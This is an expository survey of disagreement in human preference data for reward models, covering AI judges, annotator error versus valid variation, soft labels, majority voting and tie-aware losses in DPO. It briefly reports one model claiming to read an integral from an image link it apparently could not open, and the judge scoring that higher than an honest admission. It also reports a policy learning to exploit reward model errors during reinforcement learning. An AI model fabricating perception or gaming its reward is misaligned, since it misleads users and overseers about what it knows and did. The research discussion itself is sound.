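AI judges also tend to pick a winner when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested one using a widely used judging prompt from Chatbot Arena. On MultiPref, it declared a winner for 74% of pairs where annotators disagreed, 73% of pairs where they agreed on a preference, and 43% of pairs where they agreed on a tie. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57%, 65% and 52%.

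This affects developers whose models follow a consistent policy in doubtful cases, such as refusing when a request may be unsafe. When people disagreed about a potentially harmful request and only one of the two answers complied, the judge preferred the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. For unclear prompts, its scores averaged 8.48 out of 10 for answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 for answers that asked the user what they meant.

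Zhang and colleagues then used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that an AI judge grades. On 21 of these prompts, the models disagreed about whether to comply, and the judge preferred compliance every time. On six of the unclear prompts, one model asked a clarifying question, and that model lost five times.

One of the most divisive prompts contained a link to a picture of an integral. GPT-4 Turbo replied that it could not view images, asked the user to type out the integral and scored 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the picture, claimed to read the integral from it and scored 8. If neither model could open the link, the judge gave a higher score to the response that made up an integral than to the one that admitted it could not see the picture.

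Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, because a judge that always prefers one reasonable policy will penalise models that follow another. Removing them would make the overall scores fairer but would also remove cases like the integral, where one policy may be clearly better. Reporting scores on the divisive prompts separately would avoid both problems.

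### Telling an error from a legitimate difference

In 2022, Barbara Plank introduced the term *human label variation* for disagreement in which annotators choose different labels for valid reasons. Xu and colleagues, including Plank, describe how researchers first discarded such variation as noise and later used it to improve their models. They argue that the variation should now count as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because alignment is supposed to preserve diverse human values. They want developers to recruit annotators as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents, and to publish each annotator's labels. Their argument does not apply to labels from someone who misread the instructions, so a developer who accepts it still needs a way to tell valid variation from error.

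Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tested one way. Their task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure had two rounds:

1. Four annotators each labelled 500 items. They could choose several labels, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each.
2. At least a month later, the same people read all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

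A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation. By this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels (about 15%) were errors. With these removed, the items still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50, which suggests that errors and valid differences each made up a good deal of the disagreement.

Whether a label counts as an error can depend on the rule used to judge it. In one item, the first sentence is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction and later rejected their own explanation for the label, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label is an error under a rule that follows the annotator's second opinion, but valid under one that follows the majority of the other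 annotators. The change of mind does not prove that the label was an error, since the annotator had just read three other people's arguments.

The method is slow, taking each annotator about five minutes per item. It also loses some information about lack of evidence, because the second round left out the 331 "I don't know" answers that annotators gave in the first round when no label seemed suitable. For preference data, a developer could run the second round on a sample. NVIDIA already collects written justifications for HelpSteer3, so annotators would only have to judge whether each justification supports its verdict.

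Other researchers define error by a fixed rule. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats disagreement as legitimate if one annotator calls two answers "good" and "normal" and another calls them "good" and "bad", because both rank the first answer higher. It treats labels that contradict the recorded preference as noise and filters them out. This is easy to automate, but the filter would also delete the label of an annotator who had good reasons to prefer the other answer, which a conflict label should record.

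A split vote can hide agreement, because a forced choice makes people pick one of several answers they would accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, a study of feedback in Malaysia, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people, though not always the same two people. When a single winner was chosen per prompt, the third answer won only 14 times, although a majority accepted it for 73 prompts. People may accept two answers while clearly preferring one, but someone who picks a different answer from the majority does not necessarily object to the majority's choice.

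### What a split means depends on the annotators' role

A valid disagreement can still be irrelevant to the developer. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can have:

- **Extension:** they apply the designers' own views to cases that the designers have no time to judge.
- **Evidence:** they provide independent evidence about a fact, or about what a community believes or prefers.
- **Authority:** they represent the public and have some right to decide how the system should behave.

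The same 3–1 vote means something different in each role.

| Role | What the split means | How to respond |
|---|---|---|
| extension | someone failed to match the designers' view, or the guidelines do not cover the case | ask the designers and correct the label or the guidelines |
| evidence about a fact | the evidence conflicts | check the fact, or use the majority if most annotators are reliable |
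| evidence about a community | the community may be divided | record the proportions |
| authority | representatives want different things | settle the conflict by a fair procedure |

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT mostly fits the first role. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they used agreement with their own labels to help select annotators. That makes sense when annotators serve as an extension of the researchers. If the annotators were supposed to represent the public, it would wrongly exclude people for disagreeing with the researchers.

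Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each quality. The company can usually decide tone and style, because no single tone is correct and the product belongs to the company. Judging whether a medication dose is accurate requires evidence about a fact, while judging whether a word is offensive requires evidence about a community. For politically controversial questions, Coyne favours authority. On this view, much of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found does not need a conflict label. Verbosity was the most common cause in both datasets, and a company with a house style could settle many of those disagreements with one sentence in its guidelines. A company that wants to adapt response length to each user would still need the individual votes.

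The choice of role also determines whose votes count. According to *Whose Gold?*, the expert majority and the crowdworker majority preferred opposite responses in about one in eleven MultiPref pairs. A developer would follow the experts on a question of fact, but not on what the public finds offensive. A ranking of six models was the same with either group's votes, but a reward model learns from individual pairs, where the reversals do not cancel out as they do in a ranking.

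Experts may also disagree about values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. They disagreed about clinical frameworks and norms. More facts will not settle such a dispute, so someone has to decide which framework the system should follow.

Few existing datasets can support the authority role, which in Coyne's account requires a random or representative group and a developer who agrees to be bound by its decisions. Four annotators per pair are also too few to show how a community is divided. If a community is split 50–50, four randomly chosen members will vote 3–1 half of the time and unanimously one time in eight.

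Some splits involve no disagreement. If the form asks only which answer is "more helpful", one annotator may answer from the company's point of view, another from the public's and a third from their own. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain the low agreement in many datasets. A developer who records such a split as a conflict would be mistaking a fault in the instructions for a disagreement between annotators.

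### Conflict between people and conflict within one person

All of these readings assume that annotators would vote the same way if asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this by asking ten people to repeat their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases, and were less consistent when they had first called an answer only "slightly better". In some of the other 32%, they may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the opposite preference.

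Inconsistency of this size could explain a lot of disagreement. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and each annotator independently picks it 80% of the time. The same person would then give the same verdict twice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), as in the experiment. Four such annotators would all agree on only 41% of pairs and split on the other 59%, even though they share the same view. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged. The comparison is crude because the tasks differ and both forms allowed ties, but it shows that a high rate of splits is not by itself evidence of lasting differences between people. Zhang and colleagues' list of causes doesn't establish such differences either, since one person can also waver between a long answer and a short one.

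Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this kind of inconsistency in PRISM, where some people had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the first annotator as having no real opinion and the second as switching between two reasonable standards, because a neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive. In this report's terms, the first case is closer to a no-evidence label and the second to a conflict label.

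Researchers classified 44 cases in which scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% to a lack of any real preference and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. These percentages cover only cases that were already inconsistent, and the researchers inferred the reasons from the content. A person who changes their score may have seen both sides each time, or only one side each time.

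Repeating questions also misses annotators who consistently interpret a criterion differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass a consistency test and still disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for detecting these differences, such as interviewing annotators about how they understood the question.

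What a dataset can show about conflict therefore depends on what its developers collected:

| Data | What it can show |
|---|---|
| one majority label per pair | neither kind of conflict |
| one vote from each of several people | that people gave different verdicts |
| repeated votes from the same people | whether each person's verdict is stable |
| separate reasons for and against, from each person | whether one person sees evidence on both sides |

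MultiPref and HelpSteer2 release individual votes, so they reach the second row. The votes can show that one annotator preferred A and another preferred B, but not whether either would make the same choice next week, or whether an annotator who chose A also saw good reasons to choose B.

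## Soft labels, and when binary labels lose nothing

Suppose four annotators compare two answers and three of them prefer A. A developer can train on the majority label "A", on all four votes, or on one soft label that gives A a probability of 0.75. Training on the four votes is equivalent to training on the soft label, and this equivalence is the basis of the strongest argument for a form with two buttons. If people's clicks split in the right proportions, the data already contain the disagreement, and a third button would mostly reduce the number of clicks needed.

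### Where a soft label puts the margin

With z for the soft label and d for the reward margin, the loss for one pair is the weighted sum that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, with z and 1 − z as the weights:

loss = −[z log σ(d) + (1 − z) log σ(−d)]

Its slope is σ(d) − z, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability σ(d) equals z. That happens at

d = log(z / (1 − z))

| Soft label z | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
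|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best margin d | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 4.60 | no limit |

A label of 0.5 pulls the margin to zero, as a tie did in 2017, while a hard label for A (z = 1) puts no limit on how large the margin can grow.

If the developer trains on the four votes separately, each of the three votes for A has a slope of σ(d) − 1, and the vote for B has a slope of σ(d). The average is σ(d) − 0.75, the same slope as for a soft label of 0.75. This method requires no probabilities from annotators, only that the developer train on every vote. A majority label replaces the 0.75 with 1, which removes the limit on the margin.

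### Labels that are right on average

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extend this argument to forms with any number of options. They give each option a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "A is better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "B is better". They assume only that the labels for a pair average out to the share of the population that prefers A.

Suppose that share is 0.8. A two-button form meets the assumption if 80% of annotators press A. A form with a "same" button meets it if 60% press A and 40% press "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the developer then removes the "same" button and those 40% toss a coin to choose, A again gets 80% of the votes.

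Because the loss is linear in z, only the average label affects the expected loss. Liu and colleagues prove that every reward model has the same expected loss under any two forms that meet the assumption. The best reward model is therefore the same, and with enough data a binary form loses nothing.

With limited data, finer labels help because they vary less. In the example, binary labels have a variance of 0.16 around 0.8, while the mixture of 0.5s and 1s has a variance of 0.06. Liu and colleagues describe this benefit using Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a family of models can fit noise. To calculate it, one gives each training example's loss a random plus or minus sign and finds the largest average that any model in the family can reach. They prove that finer labels never increase this quantity. Because Rademacher complexity is part of an upper limit on how much worse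 a model can do on new data than on its training data, the theorem does not establish how much accuracy a developer would gain.

To measure the gain, Liu and colleagues trained two small reward models, based on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. They used a larger reward model to assign each pair a "true" probability, then drew random labels that averaged out to that probability. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, which contains other kinds of pairs.

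| Labels | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The choice of labels made little difference on familiar data. On RewardBench, however, adding a third label level raised the score by more than three points, and adding two more levels raised it by less than one further point.

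When the true probability was 0.65, binary labels favoured the less popular answer 35% of the time, but three-level labels never did, because the simulated annotators chose only between "A" and "same". Real annotators would sometimes choose B too. If 70% choose A, 20% "same" and 10% B, the labels average 0.8 with a variance of 0.11, whereas simulated labels with the same average have a variance of 0.06. One such real label is as informative as about one and a half binary votes, compared with almost three for a simulated label. The experiment gave each pair a single label, so it did not test whether a developer could do as well by collecting a few more binary votes.

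In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties but kept the number of training pairs at 32,768, so each tie replaced a verdict.

| Share of ties | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
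| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Training only on ties fails, since a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score. Smaller shares of ties raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 0.4 to 1.7 points. On RewardBench, three of the six mixtures did better than training without ties and three did worse. The clearest effect was on confidence. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the loss on held-out pairs fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. A loss as high as 6.48 means the model was very confident about some pairs it got wrong.

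### What majority voting loses

Majority voting, however, breaks the link between the label and the share of people who prefer A, because it records every pair as if all annotators agreed. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that, on an average pair, 63% of annotators sided with the majority in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in a dataset of Reddit summaries.

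Asking more people makes this worse. If 70% of a population prefer A, a majority of three random voters will choose A 78% of the time, and a majority of 25 will choose it 98% of the time. A reward model trained on the 25-person majority votes will therefore predict that almost everyone prefers A. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) also concludes from theory that models trained on separate votes should be calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match real frequencies, while models trained on majority votes should become less calibrated as the number of votes per item grows.

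Experiments on preference data mostly agree about how soft labels affect calibration, but not about how they affect accuracy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares ordinary Bradley–Terry models trained on vote shares with ones trained on majority labels. The table shows the results for MultiPref. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

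| Model size | RewardBench accuracy, vote shares | RewardBench accuracy, majority | Brier score on PPE-P, vote shares | Brier score on PPE-P, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| 3 billion | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.234 | 0.275 |

Majority labels gave the two smaller models higher accuracy. But on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, all three models trained on majority labels gave worse probabilities than a model that always answers 50%. On HelpSteer2, neither kind of label had a consistent advantage.

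The researchers then used the 3-billion-parameter reward models to train a language model. The majority-label model had been more accurate on RewardBench, but its results soon deteriorated during reinforcement learning because the language model learned to exploit its errors. The vote-share model held up better. The experiment was small and used another reward model in place of human judges, but it suggests that benchmark accuracy can hide the damage from majority voting.

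Image classification gives a cleaner comparison. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) took images that many people had labeled and trained a classifier on one randomly drawn vote per image in each round. Its loss against the full distribution of people's labels was 0.505, compared with 0.510 for soft labels and 0.728 for majority labels. Accuracy differed by only about one point. When they kept five votes per image, individual votes did slightly better than soft labels. But the classifier has to be trained on the different votes. When they kept the same drawn vote for 50 rounds at a time, the loss rose to 0.669. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) likewise found that soft labels matched or beat majority labels on accuracy in three datasets of images and text, and brought predictions 32% closer to the annotators' distribution.

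Several votes may also be more useful than one person's finer rating. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) trained reward models to give wider margins to stronger preferences in MultiPref. Measuring strength by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Using response time did not help. Annotators may be poor judges of how strong their preferences are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left its inconsistent "slightly better" labels out of later tests.

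Soft labels can also do harm. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) studies models that score each step of a solution. To label a step, the researchers had a language model finish the solution from that step eight times. Soft and hard labels worked about equally well before the data was filtered, but hard labels were substantially better afterward. A step is either correct or not, and if only five of eight attempts succeed from a correct step, the rest of the problem may just be difficult. The soft label then reflects that difficulty, when the model has to learn whether the step is correct. A frequency is a good label only if the model is meant to predict the frequency itself.

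Two other results limit the case for richer labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that soft labels improved DPO-style training, but that weighting the loss by z and 1 − z did less well than the paper's own method. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that adding ratings of "good", "normal" or "bad" to its preference pairs changed average scores on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points.

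### When people who don't know share a habit

Liu and colleagues call their assumption the "wisdom of the crowd", after a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Feedback labels average out this well only if people who find both answers reasonable, or who know nothing about the subject, don't share a habit that decides their choice.

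Suppose answer A to the tenant's question is short and answer B is long. Sixty percent of the annotators know some tenancy law, and 70% of those prefer A. The other 40% know none, and 80% of them pick the longer answer. A then gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50% of the votes.

| Who votes, and how | Share for A | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| only those who know | 70% | 0.85 |
| everyone, and those who don't know toss a coin | 62% | 0.49 |
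| everyone, and 80% of those who don't know pick the longer answer | 50% | 0 |

Random votes shrink A's margin but leave A ahead. A shared habit of favoring long answers cancels out a clear preference among the people who know the subject. In this pool, a short answer needs more than 70% of the informed votes to win, while a long one needs only 30%.

Adding more annotators makes the wrong result more likely. If 65% of the informed annotators prefer A, A gets 47% of all votes, so a majority of nine annotators will favour B 57% of the time, and a majority of a thousand about 97% of the time. Training on every vote doesn't solve this either, because a reward model will learn to score longer answers higher, whereas votes cast by coin toss don't follow any feature of the answers that it could learn.

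It is unclear how strong the habit is in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which annotators tended to choose the longer answer, and one in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. But in the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers were only about three words longer on average. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, found that people favoured the longer answer when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. None of these results separates annotators who knew the subject from those who didn't, so the 80% in the example is only an illustration.

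Annotators may also favour features other than length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that several superficial features were unevenly distributed between the answers people chose and those they rejected. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift many annotators' judgements in the same direction, which averaging would not correct.

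Correcting for length after the fact is difficult because a longer answer is sometimes better. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two such corrections reduced overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people had good reason to want a longer answer. A "can't tell" button deals with the problem earlier, when people give their answers. If the 40% who know nothing press it and the developer excludes their answers, A's share returns to 70%.

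A "same" button is less effective. If those 40% press it, A's share is 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62%. However, the button allows a cheap test of the assumption that labels are right on average. If they were, both forms would give the same average label for this pair, but the two-button form gives 0.50 and the form with "same" gives 0.62. A developer can show a few hundred pairs to two random groups of annotators, one with each form, and compare the averages. A difference would show that at least one form is biased, although agreement would not prove that both are unbiased.

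### What a soft 0.5 leaves out

If the assumption holds and the developer keeps every vote, binary labels preserve conflict between people as the share of votes for each label, but they don't preserve conflict within one person.

A frequency also gives little information about who disagrees. If annotators split 50–50 on each of two pairs, the same half may have preferred the longer answer both times, or the two splits may be unrelated. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures of annotators fit the same vote shares, so a developer who wants to find opposing groups has to store which annotator cast each vote.

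A soft label of 0.5 is especially ambiguous. If the developer counts "can't tell" as half a vote for each side, 0.5 can mean that the judges rated the two responses as tied, that they split evenly, or that none of them could judge the pair. Training treats all three cases the same. Storing the number of votes other than "can't tell" alongside the label would identify the pairs that nobody could judge, and a loss that treats a tie as a separate outcome could distinguish ties from even splits.

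The difference affects what a reward model should learn. Suppose nine out of ten lawyers prefer A, which gives a best margin of 2.20. Ten more people look at the pair, and the developer records each of their labels as 0.5. The average label falls to 0.7 and the best margin to 0.85. If those ten are lawyers who found the answers equally good, or who split five against five, the smaller margin is correct. If they know no tenancy law, the margin should have stayed at 2.20.

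## Loss functions that learn from ties

A soft label of 0.5 records a tie as half a win for each answer because the Bradley–Terry model allows only two outcomes. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published an extension in 1967 that adds a tie as a third outcome, and Roger Davidson published another in 1970. Both keep one score per answer and add a parameter, ν, that sets how common ties are. A developer can use either formula in place of the Bradley–Terry formula, in a reward model or in DPO.

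### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper started from the limits of perception. One can read the Bradley–Terry model as a noisy comparison, in which an annotator perceives the true margin d plus a random error and picks A if the result is above zero. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, this happens with probability σ(d). Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges cannot notice a small difference, so they added a threshold, α. The annotator picks A if the perceived margin is above α, picks B if it is below −α, and otherwise declares a tie:

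P(A wins) = σ(d − α)
P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)
P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)

With ν = e^α, the last line simplifies to (ν² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins). If the threshold is zero, ν is 1, there are no ties, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

As a side effect, the threshold changes the ratio of A's wins to B's. In the Bradley–Terry model, this ratio is e^d, or 7.4 at d = 2. In the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3, it is 16.5 at the same margin. Davidson wanted to keep the ratio at e^d and make the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product).

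Those two requirements settle the formula. Give a win for A the weight e^(d/2) and a win for B the weight e^(−d/2). Their ratio is e^d, as required, and their geometric mean is 1 whatever the margin. A tie therefore gets a constant weight, 2ν. Dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities:

P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)
P(B wins) = e^(−d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)
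P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, chose ν so that evenly matched answers tie half the time. That requires ν = 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and ν = 1 in Davidson's.

| Model | Margin d | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
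| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Bradley–Terry | 2 | 0.88 | – | 0.12 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

The two models agree when the answers are evenly matched, but Davidson's predicts more ties as the gap grows.

With ν = 1, Davidson's formula gives the same probabilities as two independent Bradley–Terry votes on half the margin, if a 2–0 vote counts as a win and a 1–1 vote as a tie. At d = 2, each vote goes to A with probability σ(1) = 0.73, so A wins both with probability 0.73² = 0.53. The formula therefore cannot distinguish one person who finds two answers equal from two people who disagree about them.

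### How far each label moves the margin

Suppose a reward model scores A above B by a margin of 2, and is then trained on one more label for the same pair. The slope of the loss determines how strongly that label changes the margin. A negative slope widens the margin and a positive one narrows it.

| Label | Slope of the loss at d = 2 |
|---|---|
| hard label "A" | −0.12 |
| hard label "B" | +0.88 |
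| soft label of 0.5 | +0.38 |
| Rao–Kupper tie, ν = 3 | +0.67 |
| Davidson tie, ν = 1 | +0.23 |
| deleted pair | 0 |

In all three losses, the slope for a tie is proportional to the difference between the two win probabilities. Under Rao–Kupper it is the whole difference, 0.71 − 0.04. It is half the difference under Davidson, (0.53 − 0.07)/2, and for the soft label, (0.88 − 0.12)/2. All three slopes are zero at d = 0, so a tie has no effect on a pair that the model already scores as equal.

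A tie's influence depends on its slope relative to that of a win, and wins also have steeper slopes in the tie-aware models. At d = 2, another label for A has a slope of −0.29 under Rao–Kupper and −0.27 under Davidson, compared with −0.12 under Bradley–Terry. One tie therefore cancels about 3.2 labels for A with a soft 0.5, about 2.3 under Rao–Kupper, and about 0.9 under Davidson.

Deleting the pair is right if the annotator pressed "tie" because they could not judge, but if the answers are equal, it leaves an unjustified lead of 2.

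### Ties in DPO

Chen and colleagues put both formulas into DPO and tested them on translation and summarization. Nobody had declared the ties in these experiments, so the researchers had to construct them:

- **Translation:** A language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric called BLEURT scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For Chinese to English, this gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind.
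- **Summarization:** The researchers first trained a model with ordinary DPO on a dataset of summaries in which every pair already had a winner. For each prompt, they then treated the pair with the smallest margin under that model as a tie. This gave about 14,000 tied pairs.

The experiments compared ordinary DPO on the clear pairs, ordinary DPO on all pairs, and the two tie-aware versions on all pairs. Ordinary DPO treated each tied pair as a hard preference. In the translation experiments, the winner was whichever sentence BLEURT scored slightly higher.

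Adding ties to ordinary DPO made the translations and summaries worse at nearly every setting, which supports the common practice of deleting them. With ties included, the tie-aware versions reached about the same quality as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, and their outputs stayed closer to those of the reference model.

Chen and colleagues describe this closeness as regularization. If people are equally likely to prefer either answer, the ideal DPO model keeps the ratio between the two answers' probabilities the same as in the reference model. Each tied pair therefore limits how far training can move the model. The effect was strongest in translation, where half of the training pairs were ties. A developer who wants only the highest quality gains little from this, since deleting the ties gave similar results. But staying close to the reference model helps preserve abilities that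 the preference data does not cover.

Ties affected the margins more. The table shows the average margin and its standard deviation on new translation pairs, at the weakest of the three regularization settings tested. It also shows the share of pairs each model correctly classified as clear or tied.

| Training | Margin, clear pairs | Margin, tied pairs | Correct, clear pairs | Correct, tied pairs |
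|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| ordinary DPO, all pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao–Kupper DPO, all pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| Davidson DPO, all pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.9% |

(The last row uses Davidson's formula to classify the pairs, and the others use Rao–Kupper's. With these values of ν, a pair counts as tied if its margin is below about 1.39 under Davidson or 0.85 under Rao–Kupper, in either direction.)

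The model trained without ties gave tied pairs an average margin close to zero, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For most tied pairs, it had a near-certain preference for one of the translations (a margin of 13 means practical certainty). Its margin is therefore a badly misleading measure of confidence, even though the translations themselves were good.

The main comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, ordinary DPO with a soft label of 0.5 for each tie. That label also pulls the margin towards zero, so it might have produced much of the same benefit. The experiments show that a developer should not give ties arbitrary winners, but they don't establish that the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula is necessary.

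### Do scores suffer when the form has no tie button?

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* examines the more common case in which the data contains no ties because the form never offered them. It assumes that people's judgements follow the Rao–Kupper model and that anyone who would have pressed "tie" tosses a coin. A's share of the votes is then P(A wins) plus half of P(tie), and a Bradley–Terry reward model fits its margin to that share. The fitted margin is always too small. With ν = 3, the formula in the paper gives:

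| True margin | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted margin | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.61 | 3.51 |

The error can never exceed log((1 + ν²)/2ν), which is 0.51 here. But the error is a large share of a small margin, about a quarter when the true margin is 0.5. Small margins are common. When ten reward models scored a preference dataset from Anthropic, their average margin was between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of the pairs.

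This bias only makes the fitted margin inaccurate as a measure of the underlying gap. The fitted margin still has the right sign, increases with the true margin, and predicts forced choices correctly. The theory of soft labels guarantees only the last of these.

The size and shape of the bias also depend on the assumed model of ties. If people followed Davidson's model with ν = 1, the fitted margin would be exactly half of the true one for every pair, and a developer could correct that by doubling all the scores. Under Rao–Kupper, rescaling wouldn't correct the bias. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A leads C by 2, and the fitted margins would be 0.77, 0.77 and 1.61. The first two add up to only 1.54, so no set of three scores fits all three comparisons, although a mismatch of 0.07 would rarely matter.

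The paper proposes a correction for existing datasets. Each fitted margin corresponds to exactly one true margin, so the loss can include the bias and recover the true margin, which is larger. Choosing ν is difficult because a dataset without ties contains no direct evidence of how often people would have declared one.

In the paper's experiments, models trained with ties did better than models trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Again, other language models, not people, added the ties to an existing dataset, because datasets with human ties are scarce and new annotation is expensive. The paper's evidence that people often see ties is also indirect, since it consists of pairs that the ten reward models scored as nearly equal on average. In one pair, a user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One answer lists several themes, and the other talks about homelessness and poverty in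 general. The average margin was 0.0, but readers are unlikely to find these answers equally good.

### Ties that people declared

Both formulas assume that the chance of a tie depends only on the score gap. Researchers can test this assumption on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people chose the ties themselves.

Closely matched models tie more often. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 votes that named a winner. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% for pairs in which the stronger model won at most 60% of those votes. A pair's tie rate had a correlation of −0.575 with the size of the stronger model's lead.

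Tie rates may even fall faster than the formulas predict as models become less evenly matched. In the median pair in Lee's data, the stronger model won about 82% of decisive votes. If evenly matched models tie 21% of the time, Davidson's formula predicts a tie rate of about 17% for that pair, and Rao–Kupper's predicts about 15%. Both are above the observed median of 11.4%. This is only a rough check, because medians over many pairs need not follow the curve for any single pair.

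Closeness in score does not fully explain how often two models tie. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) sorted 1.8 million Arena votes by how the two models were related. Two versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes, two sizes from the same generation in 43%, and unrelated models in 35%. (These rates are higher than Lee's, probably because they include "both are bad" votes.) Because related models also tend to have closer scores, Bakshi and colleagues compared pairs with similar score gaps. Sizes from the same generation still tied more often than unrelated models at every level of closeness, and versions of the same model did so at three of the four levels that included such pairs.

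A likely reason is that related models write alike. Voters called ties more often when two models' answers were worded more similarly, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.43. But when voters did pick a winner between related models, their votes were more lopsided than the models' scores implied. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while results against other models implied 60.3%. A single threshold for noticing a difference cannot easily explain both more ties and more lopsided wins.

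Bakshi and colleagues therefore fitted Davidson's model with a different tie parameter for each kind of relationship. Most of the improvement in predicting new votes came from the tie parameters. The improvement was small, about 0.1% of the loss, and hardly changed the order of the leaderboard.

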